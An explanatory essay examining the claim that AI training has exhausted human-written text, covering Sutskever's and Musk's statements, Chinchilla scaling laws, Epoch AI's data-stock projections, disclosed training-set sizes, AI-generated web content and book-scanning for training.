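# Have AI Systems Already Absorbed Human Knowledge, and Does That Limit Further Progress?

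## The claim that AI has used up human knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Developers gather web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and train a model to predict that text piece by piece. Since late 2024, prominent people in the field have claimed that AI companies have already used nearly everything humanity has written. Some commentators conclude from this that progress in AI must slow or stop.

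### What Sutskever and Musk said

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. That December he gave a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about a paper he had presented there ten years before. In the talk, *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks* (2024), he credited a decade of progress to training very large neural networks on very large datasets. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and bigger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said the field had reached "peak data", and predicted that pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) would "unquestionably end".

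Sutskever still expected AI to progress. He thought the existing data would take the field quite far, and he listed three things people were trying next: agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps; synthetic data, which is training text written by a model; and more computing power spent while a model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he described synthetic data as a "big challenge". He also showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in mammals, in which most mammals fall along one line and the close relatives of humans fall along a steeper one. He saw this as a precedent for finding a second way to scale after the first, and he had no doubt that the field would find one. He ended the talk by discussing superintelligence.

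The oil comparison is a bit awkward because data, unlike oil, can be used again. The Decoder noted this and took the worry to be about the knowledge in the data, which copying files does not increase. "Peak" is also a weaker term than "used up", since an oil field at peak production still has plenty of oil in it.

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said in a livestreamed interview in January 2025 that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" (Fortune, 2025). He said this had happened in 2024. In a longer quotation in Nairametrics (2025), he describes that knowledge as the entire internet, all books ever written and all interesting videos. He concluded that only synthetic data could add to the supply. He did not expect AI progress to slow. Sherwood News' *Musk* quotes his forecast, from the same interview, that within three or four years at most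 AI would manage nearly any cognitive task that does not involve atoms.

So the two most quoted sources for the premise both reject the conclusion that sceptics of the whole approach draw from it. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, describes how these sceptics seized on Sutskever's remark to Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and on similar leaks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to argue that "deep learning is hitting a wall". CFG replied that pretraining is only one part of how developers build these systems.

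Both men have since complicated their original statements. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever put the end of the data in the future, saying that pretraining "will run out" at some point. He divided recent history into an age of research (2012 to 2020) and an age of scaling (2020 to 2025), and argued that research was now coming back, "just with big computers". He now thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise far worse than people do. A fifteen-year-old, he argued, has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply". On 28 November, as The Decoder reported, he clarified that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing.

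Musk later described the exhausted corpus as badly flawed. In a post of 21 June 2025, reproduced in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge*, he announced that xAI's model Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. The Decoder discussed the plan alongside earlier cases of xAI adjusting Grok's behaviour, so the motive may have had as much to do with Grok's answers as with a shortage of text. Still, the plan seems inconsistent with his January statement, because if a model can supply information that the corpus lacks, the corpus does not set the limit on progress.

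Pretraining has not ended yet. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. They found that the models' errors in predicting a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) drew the conclusion in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, from the same figures. The trend alone does not show whether more text, better text or better methods caused the change.

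### How training works

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, about 0.8 of an English word on average, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

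The usual score for a model's predictions is the loss, which Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* as average surprise. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit; at one in four it is 2 bits, and at one in a thousand about 10. The loss is the mean of these values over all the tokens, and lower is better. It is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, which makes pretraining a kind of compression. The better a model captures the regularities of a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it.

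Sutskever told Patel that nobody had to think about which data to use for pretraining, because the answer was everything. That is why the claim that AI has used up human knowledge sounds plausible.

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from graded attempts. In its simplest form, as Sutskever described it, the model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards solving a problem, something grades the solution, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step. This requires problems and a way to grade solutions, but no one needs to have written the solutions beforehand. Based on what people were posting on Twitter, Sutskever believed companies already used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

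An AI chatbot can search the web while it answers. Software fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input without changing the model's parameters. The chatbot can therefore use a page that was not in its training data, but it keeps nothing from that page afterwards unless a separate system stores the text.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The exhaustion argument gets its numbers from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from the size of a model and the amount of training text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls them one of the most critical empirical findings in the field: as models, datasets and computing power grow, loss falls along a predictable curve. The formula people cite most comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to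 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. It shrinks as D grows.
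- A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours off a graph in the original paper, refitted the formula, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original team confirmed that the error arose because their fitting procedure had stopped too early. In the paper's natural-logarithm units, an E of 1.82 equals the average surprise of a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

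Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, which gave the law its nickname, and comparing it with Gopher, DeepMind's existing large model. Chinchilla had the same computing budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The two penalties below come from putting both models into the corrected formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
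| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties together | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. At its size, one percent more text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as one percent more parameters. For Chinchilla, the two would have helped about equally, as they should when a fixed compute budget is put to its best use. Chinchilla's predicted loss was less than 0.03 below Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on the exam questions, so loss is a poor guide to how much a change will matter to a user.

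The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from such runs. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion, and 216.2 trillion for 10 trillion. The constants they published for one of their three methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two, but the corrected constants also give about 20. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the two should grow in proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computing power requires about ten times as much text. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, it would have required only about three times as much, so the worry about running out of text comes partly from the revision of that law.

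Developers now go well beyond 20 to 1. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than the ratio prescribes because small models are cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, further increases the demand for text.

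In these terms, the exhaustion argument is that if the amount of training text, D, is fixed, no increase in model size, N, can push the loss below E + B/D^β. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would remove the 0.08 of loss due to limited size but not the 0.08 due to limited text.

That floor is real within the formula, but the formula covers less than people tend to assume. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used in training, so every token was new to their models, and their fit can't be used to estimate the benefit of training on the same text a second or tenth time. The formula also has no term for text quality, and it predicts loss at the end of pretraining, so it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning and web search.

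### The argument, premise by premise

People rarely write the whole argument out. In full it runs something like this:

1. Developers have trained models on nearly all human intellectual output.
2. Models have absorbed that output.
3. Past progress came from adding more of it.
4. Nothing else can take its place.

So progress will stop.

The conclusion holds only if all of these premises are true. If models have taken in only part of what they read, they can still learn more from the same text. If progress had other sources, those may continue. If there is a substitute for human text, the shortage hardly matters.

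Testing whether developers have used nearly everything requires estimating how much public text exists and when training runs would exhaust it. It also requires estimating how much of what people know ever became public text. Musk's list of the internet, books and interesting videos leaves out company records, private letters, and skills that nurses and machinists have never written down.

"Absorbed" is the vaguest word in the argument. Researchers can measure how much of its training text a model stores, and how much of that it can produce when asked in different words. They can also test whether training further on the same text, or on rewritten versions of it, improves the model. Sutskever's remark about the fifteen-year-old counts against absorption, because if a person gets deeper understanding from a small fraction of the text, then models are failing to learn much of what it contains.

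The third premise, that progress came from adding text, is at best partly right. Chinchilla supports it, but the models from the years just before Chinchilla do not. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher as trained on 300 billion tokens each, and the larger MT-NLG 530B on 270 billion. Between GPT-3 and Gopher, the MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 60.0% through a bigger network and a different collection of documents, without any more text.

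Better text also has to be distinguished from more text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer collections cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This is weaker evidence for the premise than it first appears, because the comparison holds the computing budget fixed, so a larger collection does not simply mean that the model reads more. Much of the gain presumably came from what the newer collections contained and how their makers had filtered them. The study also used small models and fairly easy tests, and the results may differ for big companies' private data. The record since late 2024, when the text had supposedly run out, is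 the more direct test.

The broadest premise concerns whether anything can replace human text. Candidates include synthetic data, practice on problems that a computer can grade, longer reasoning before answering, and experiments. They raise the separate questions of what a system can work out from existing knowledge and what it can learn only by observing the world.

Even if all four premises are true, "stop" is a strong word for what the scaling law implies. Under the corrected constants, each doubling of the text removes a little over a fifth of the remaining text penalty, whatever the size of the collection. Gains from extra text therefore shrink steadily from the beginning, and they would not drop suddenly as the last of the text was added.

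### Two other conclusions from the same claim

Some people infer from the claim that AI has used up human knowledge that a model trained on human writing cannot become better than the humans who wrote it. If models can only imitate, that limit would hold even with endless text. The open question is whether training that rewards correct results, rather than resemblance to a human author, can make a model better than the examples it learned from.

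Others argue that if AI systems have absorbed everything people have written, they should by now have made many discoveries by connecting facts from distant fields. If they have not, either they have absorbed less than claimed, or having the facts is not enough to combine them.

These two conclusions are in tension. The puzzle depends on the assumption that a system holding all human knowledge would surpass any human expert, since no expert has read more than a small fraction of the literature. According to the ceiling argument, a system could not surpass the people whose writing it learned from at all. Someone who holds both views needs to explain whether the ceiling is the best specialist in each field or an imaginary person who is the best specialist in all of them.

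### One model, or all models together

"AI has been trained on everything" may describe a single model or all models from all developers taken together. If ten companies each trained a model on a different tenth of the world's text, the models together would have covered all of it, but each model would lack nine tenths.

Real collections overlap much more than that because every developer can draw on the same public web. They differ in licensed archives and in material a company holds privately, such as the code OpenAI used to measure its models. Outsiders cannot collect that code, and OpenAI deliberately keeps the test sample out of training.

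Sutskever and Musk were both talking about AI systems as a class. Sutskever's single internet is a supply that all developers share, and Musk named no model. The class is also the right thing to consider when judging the argument that progress will stop, because a company that has finished its own collection can still buy or license text that a rival already has. The field as a whole faces the limit only when there is nothing left for any developer to add.

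For knowledge to count as absorbed, some particular model has to hold it. A fact that only one model can recall is known to AI systems as a class, but only in a weak sense. The puzzle about missing discoveries depends even more on what a single model knows. If one model knows a result from chemistry and another knows the medical observation that would make it useful, AI systems collectively have both halves of a discovery, but none can make it unless one of the two finds the other half through a web search.

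## How much public human text exists and when training would use it all

The best-known estimate of how much text is available for training comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of human writing on the web, projected how fast training sets were growing, and calculated when training would use all of that writing. They first predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. The web had hardly changed in those two years, but their methods had, so it matters which parts of the calculation are reliable.

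### Counting the text on the web

The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte = stock of text

250 billion × 7,000 × 1/4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index instead. They picked 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in a large cleaned collection of web text. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The team took the result counts from Google's interface for programmers. Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words, so using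 it would have roughly halved the estimate.

The other two numbers are more certain. The estimate of 7,000 bytes per page comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most public training sets draw on. Four bytes per token holds for English, but code and Chinese take more tokens for the same number of bytes.

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, somewhat above the 440 trillion from the simple multiplication. Villalobos and colleagues drew each number at random from its range thousands of times and took the median of the results. This median is probably higher because the ranges are lopsided. The page count could be almost five times the central figure but is unlikely to be less than two fifths of it, and a token could be as short as two bytes but is unlikely to be longer than five.

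Applying the same arithmetic to Common Crawl's 75 billion unique web addresses gives 131 trillion tokens, close to the published figure of 130 trillion.

The team based its estimate for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, on the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure by the number of users in each of the other years, and added up the years. They treat the total as an upper limit for the indexed web.

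| Source | Central estimate, trillion tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | 760 | within a factor of about ten |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | none given |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be summed to get a total. Common Crawl is part of the indexed web, which is part of the whole web.

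### Private messages, images and video

The estimate for closed platforms, 760 trillion tokens, is the roughest of the text estimates. The team put Facebook's accumulated posts and comments at 100 trillion tokens, Twitter's at 17 trillion and Instagram's at 8 trillion. As a check, they added Reddit, which is public, at 0.6 trillion. They then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all platforms. This gave 3,000 trillion tokens based on Facebook and 140 trillion based on Reddit. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the four results.

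The estimate for instant messages starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020, at an average of 5.66 words each. It converts this to 4.5 tokens a message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. The conversion appears to multiply the word count by 0.8, the number of words in a token, when it should divide. Dividing gives about 7 tokens a message and about 260 trillion tokens a year. The estimate for email does the conversion correctly. It assumes that a tenth of all emails are unique and that each has 50 words, which gives about 625 trillion tokens a year.

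The team estimates that adding closed platforms and instant messages to the indexed web would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the point when training uses all the text by only a year and a half. They also doubt that anyone will do it. Training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits, and the writing is probably worse than what is on the web. The data is also split among competing companies, so no single training run could use all of it.

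To count images and video in tokens, researchers must decide how many tokens of text a picture is worth. Villalobos and colleagues used 30 for each image and each second of video. That is the geometric mean of a low estimate of three and the hundreds of tokens that image-reading software often uses. But their video total does not follow from that rate. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens, rather than the paper's 100 trillion. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic then gives about 4 quadrillion tokens for all video, three times the figure in the table.

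Thirty tokens a second may be far too high an estimate for video, because most of the useful information could be in the speech, which runs to at most four or five tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* counts an image or a second of video as 22 tokens and estimates that images and video together would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and conversion to tokens, it puts the total for text, images, video and audio at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The top of that range assumes 100 tokens per image, a doubling of the supply by 2030 and training on all of it ten times.

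That range is too wide to base a forecast on, and no one has shown that a language model learns as much from a second of video as from a sentence. Villalobos and colleagues therefore left pictures, video and private text out of their main calculation and used only text from the indexed web.

### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, menus and near-copies of other pages, and models learn better when such text is removed. Villalobos and colleagues cite one group that got its best results by training on a tenth of the original Common Crawl text. Another group filtered less, and models trained on its data still outperformed those trained on hand-curated collections. From such results, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, falls within that range, as its makers kept about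 15% of the tokens, according to Epoch AI.

The second adjustment, unlike the first, raises the estimate, because a model can learn from the same text more than once, although each pass adds less. The team inferred from a fitted law for repeated text that repetition could make a collection as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. They lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more than the one to four passes that developers usually make.

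Removing low-quality text leaves about a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens of public human text, or roughly 100 trillion. Multiplying by three to five to allow for useful repetition nearly reverses that cut, giving an "effective stock" of 300 to 500 trillion tokens. An effective stock of 300 trillion therefore means roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each counted about three times.

Epoch gives two figures for the effective stock, about 300 trillion and about 400 trillion tokens. In the summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper's 400 trillion figure is for 2028, when projected demand meets supply. Growth can account for most of the difference. The team assumed that the stock grows by up to 10% a year, and four years of growth at 5% to 10% would raise 300 trillion to between 365 and 440 trillion.

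These two adjustments also explain the four-year jump in the forecast. In 2022 the team had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web text could do better than those trained on hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. The finding that models can benefit from training on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five. More discoveries of this kind could move the date again, and there is no particular reason to expect them to stop.

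### When demand would catch up

The team projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. The first extends the past growth of training sets, which was about 2.4-fold a year (95% range 1.9-fold to 3-fold) across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024.

The second works from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is C = 6ND, with N parameters and D tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, N equals D/20. Substituting that gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

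D = √(20C/6)

For a training run of C = 5×10^28 operations, 20C/6 is about 1.7×10^29. The square root of that is about 4×10^14, so the run would use about 400 trillion tokens. The model would have some 20 trillion parameters. The run would take a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra, each of which Epoch had estimated at about 5×10^25 operations.

The two methods give very similar results until about 2030, after which the second projects slower growth because money, electricity and chips limit the growth of computing power. The median crossing year of 2028 follows from the first method's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and a 40-fold increase to 400 trillion would take 4.2 years at that rate.

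The 80% range for when training would use all public human text is 2026 to 2032. Uncertainty about the size of the stock widens this range less than one might expect, because demand is growing exponentially and fast. The stock could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, but at 2.4-fold growth a year, demand would go from the bottom of that range to the top in about two years and eight months. The growth rate matters at least as much. A 40-fold increase in demand takes nearly six years at 1.9-fold a year and a little over three at 3-fold.

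Overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, would exhaust the stock of text sooner. The team considered models with five times the prescribed ratio. For the same computing power, such a model has fewer parameters and is trained on √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That is close to one year's growth in demand, so the projected date moves from 2028 to 2027. At a hundred times the prescribed ratio, a developer would need ten times as much text, and the team calculated that the stock would have been fully used by 2025. Meta came close to that ratio with its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, and used about 11 times the prescribed ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because the extra training is so expensive.

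Public human text counts as "fully used" once someone carries out one training run as large as the effective stock. The model may still not have learned everything in the text, and a different model or a better training method might get more from it.

Villalobos and colleagues also expected progress to continue after training had used all the public human text. They calculated what would happen if developers kept enlarging their models while the text stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, this would eventually give as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in computing power with unlimited text, but it would take a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power to get there. They estimated that progress could continue this way for another three to six years, slowing until it reached a plateau. They thought developers would probably find ways around the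 shortage, with synthetic data among the most promising.

Paying people to write more would not solve the shortage of training text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How the forecast has held up

The projection is now old enough to test. The largest training set on the team's list for 2024 was the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest sets should have reached 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026.

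Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still publish the size of their training sets. The figures below come from the reports *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Technical report | Developer | Year | Training tokens, trillions | Trend for that year |
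|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| *Kimi K2* | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 | 36 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | NVIDIA | 2026 | 25 | 86 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek | 2026 | 32 (Flash), 33 (Pro) | 86 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVIDIA | 2026 | 20 | 86 |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Upstage | 2026 | 12 | 86 |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | SK Telecom | 2026 | 8.2 | 86 |

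Alibaba's Qwen3 matched the trend exactly in 2025, with a training set twice the size of the previous generation's. Disclosed sizes have not grown since. The largest set from 2026 is slightly smaller than Qwen3's, well under half of the projected 86 trillion tokens, and below the roughly 52 trillion projected at the slow end of the growth range. If the record keeps growing at the pace of the last two years, when it rose from 15 to 36 trillion, it will not reach 400 trillion until about 2032, the late end of Epoch's range.

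The totals also overstate how much human writing the models were trained on, because they include synthetic and repeated text. The largest category of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data, with about 49% of the tokens in the first phase and 38% in the second, combines filtered web pages with synthetic web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of six fully open models, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Upstage used 1 trillion of Solar Open 2's 12 trillion training tokens for a second pass through the best parts of the same collection.

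Counting only the text in a model's latest training run causes a smaller error in the other direction, because some new models inherit what earlier ones learned from their own training text. Upstage started Solar Open 2 with parameters copied from its predecessor. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had each model learn from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model for 1 trillion tokens.

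It is less clear why the sizes levelled off. Developers may have decided to spend their computing power elsewhere. NVIDIA trained the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on less text than the smaller Super, which suggests that more text wasn't always the best use of its budget. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, anticipated such a slowdown because companies were moving computing power into training models to reason, which needs little human text. It cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of practice for its R1 model.

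The other possibility is that good text has become hard to find well before the effective stock is used up. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, it contains only 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, about the size of the training sets in the table from Solar Open 2 up to Qwen3. A developer who relies mainly on Common Crawl could therefore be close to using all the good text in it, even though the rest of the indexed web holds several times more. Alibaba and DeepSeek do seem to have been searching more widely for text. Alibaba used an image-reading model to extract text from a large volume of PDF-like documents and raised the number of languages from 29 to 119. DeepSeek prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports.

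The text that is easy to collect runs out first, which may be why Sutskever spoke of "peak data" in 2024 while Epoch expected the supply to last until 2028. Measured against the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, even Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would be only about a third of the total, and some of them may not come from the public web. By that measure, no model in the table was trained on nearly all public human text.

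The original projection could still hold for a model from one of the leading companies. OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Epoch could only infer about 13 trillion tokens for each from estimates of the computing power used. Epoch estimates that computing power for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, which under the Chinchilla rule means the amount of text doubles. At that rate, a leading company would go from about 13 trillion tokens in 2023 to about 100 trillion in 2026, close to the projection. But that assumes the companies kept putting the same share of their computing power into pretraining, and Sutskever, for one, believed they had not.

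We can learn little about this from the open-weight models, because their developers have much less computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10^25, operations, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. For that much computing power, the Chinchilla rule calls for under 6 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek used almost six times as much text as the rule requires. The rule, however, comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. A company that had a hundred times DeepSeek's computing power and overtrained to the same degree would need ten times the text, or 330 trillion tokens, which is the whole effective stock.

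Epoch AI said in 2025 that general-purpose public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". That date is a few weeks away, and the disclosed figures don't show that this has happened, but they can't rule it out. A company could already have used all of this text, in Epoch's sense, without anyone outside the company knowing.

Disclosure by open-weight developers seems to be getting worse too. Moonshot published the training-set size of Kimi K2, but the model card that NVIDIA hosts for its successor, Kimi K3, lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed". *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found no technical report for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family on the main preprint server as of November 2026. DeepSeek still gives totals, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that the company names neither its datasets nor the sources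 of its licences.

### Blocked crawlers and pages written by AI

Epoch's model assumes that the stock of human text grows by 0% to 10% a year and that developers can access all of it, but both assumptions have become less reliable.

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, whether they may visit. Many publishers now use it to turn away AI companies. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It reported in 2024 that in a single year, site owners had closed off about 5% of C4's tokens to AI crawlers, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most important and actively maintained sites. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and blocking them does not remove the copies that Common Crawl and the developers already have.

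Losing 5% of the stock would bring forward the date when training would use it all by about three weeks. Losing a quarter of the best sites is more serious, because text from a good newspaper is more useful for training than text from a page of adverts, a difference that token counts don't measure. Similarly, Epoch AI doubts that copyright lawsuits will shrink the total much, but expects restrictions to affect books and reputable news outlets most. Large publishers can also sell access, as Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI, so their text stays available to companies that can pay.

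The other change is that AI now writes or substantially edits much of what people publish online. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used AI-detection software on almost half a million English-language pages collected by Common Crawl since 2021. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that a study by Stanford University and Imperial College London, which used a different archive, found that 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

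AI detectors make mistakes. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the software Pew used flagged about 1% of pages on .com addresses, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms. The true share of AI-written pages for July 2026 may therefore be closer to 9% than 10%, if the detector did not miss many.

The sites where developers would look for reliable text seem to have changed least. In early 2026 the software flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. That 1% is hard to distinguish from the detector's error rate, and the .gov figure is based on only about five flagged pages.

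AI-written pages have little effect on when training would use up the stock of public human text. If human writing on the web stopped growing, the stock in 2028 would be about a third smaller than with growth of 10% a year, but demand would reach it only about five months sooner. Most of the stock is older than ChatGPT, and Common Crawl has kept copies. Anyone who wants recent human text, however, now has to separate it from machine output with imperfect tools. DeepSeek already filters "batched auto-generated and templated content" out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy after repeated training on the output of earlier models.

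## Human knowledge that is not in the training text

Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 100 trillion usable tokens covers only text on the indexed web, while Musk's claim was about every book and all human knowledge. Most books, archives, medical files and company records are not openly readable on the web.

### Books

In 2010, Google counted 129,864,880 books in the world (Taycher, 2010, *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*). Its software took nearly a billion catalogue records from more than 150 sources and merged those that seemed to describe the same volume, which left about 210 million. Google then removed maps, recordings and other items that are not printed and bound, leaving 146 million, and subtracted about 16 million bound periodicals and government documents to reach the final count. The count, now sixteen years old, treats the hardcover and paperback of one text as two books,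 so the number of different texts is smaller.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 231,000 tokens per volume across about a million volumes that Google scanned at Harvard Library. At that length, 130 million books would hold 30 trillion tokens, and at the 125,000 tokens of a typical novel, they would hold 16 trillion. Either way, all the books in the world contain less text than the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3, and the missing books would add only a modest amount of text to what is on the web.

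AI companies seem to value books far above their token count. The most detailed evidence comes from a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) says Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. One of its founders downloaded at least five million pirated copies from the website Library Genesis in 2021, and the company took at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Literary Hub quotes a proposal to vendors for scanning 500,000 to two million books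 in six months. The Washington Post, quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*, reports that the company spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year.

The judge ruled that it was fair use to train on the books and to scan the ones Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

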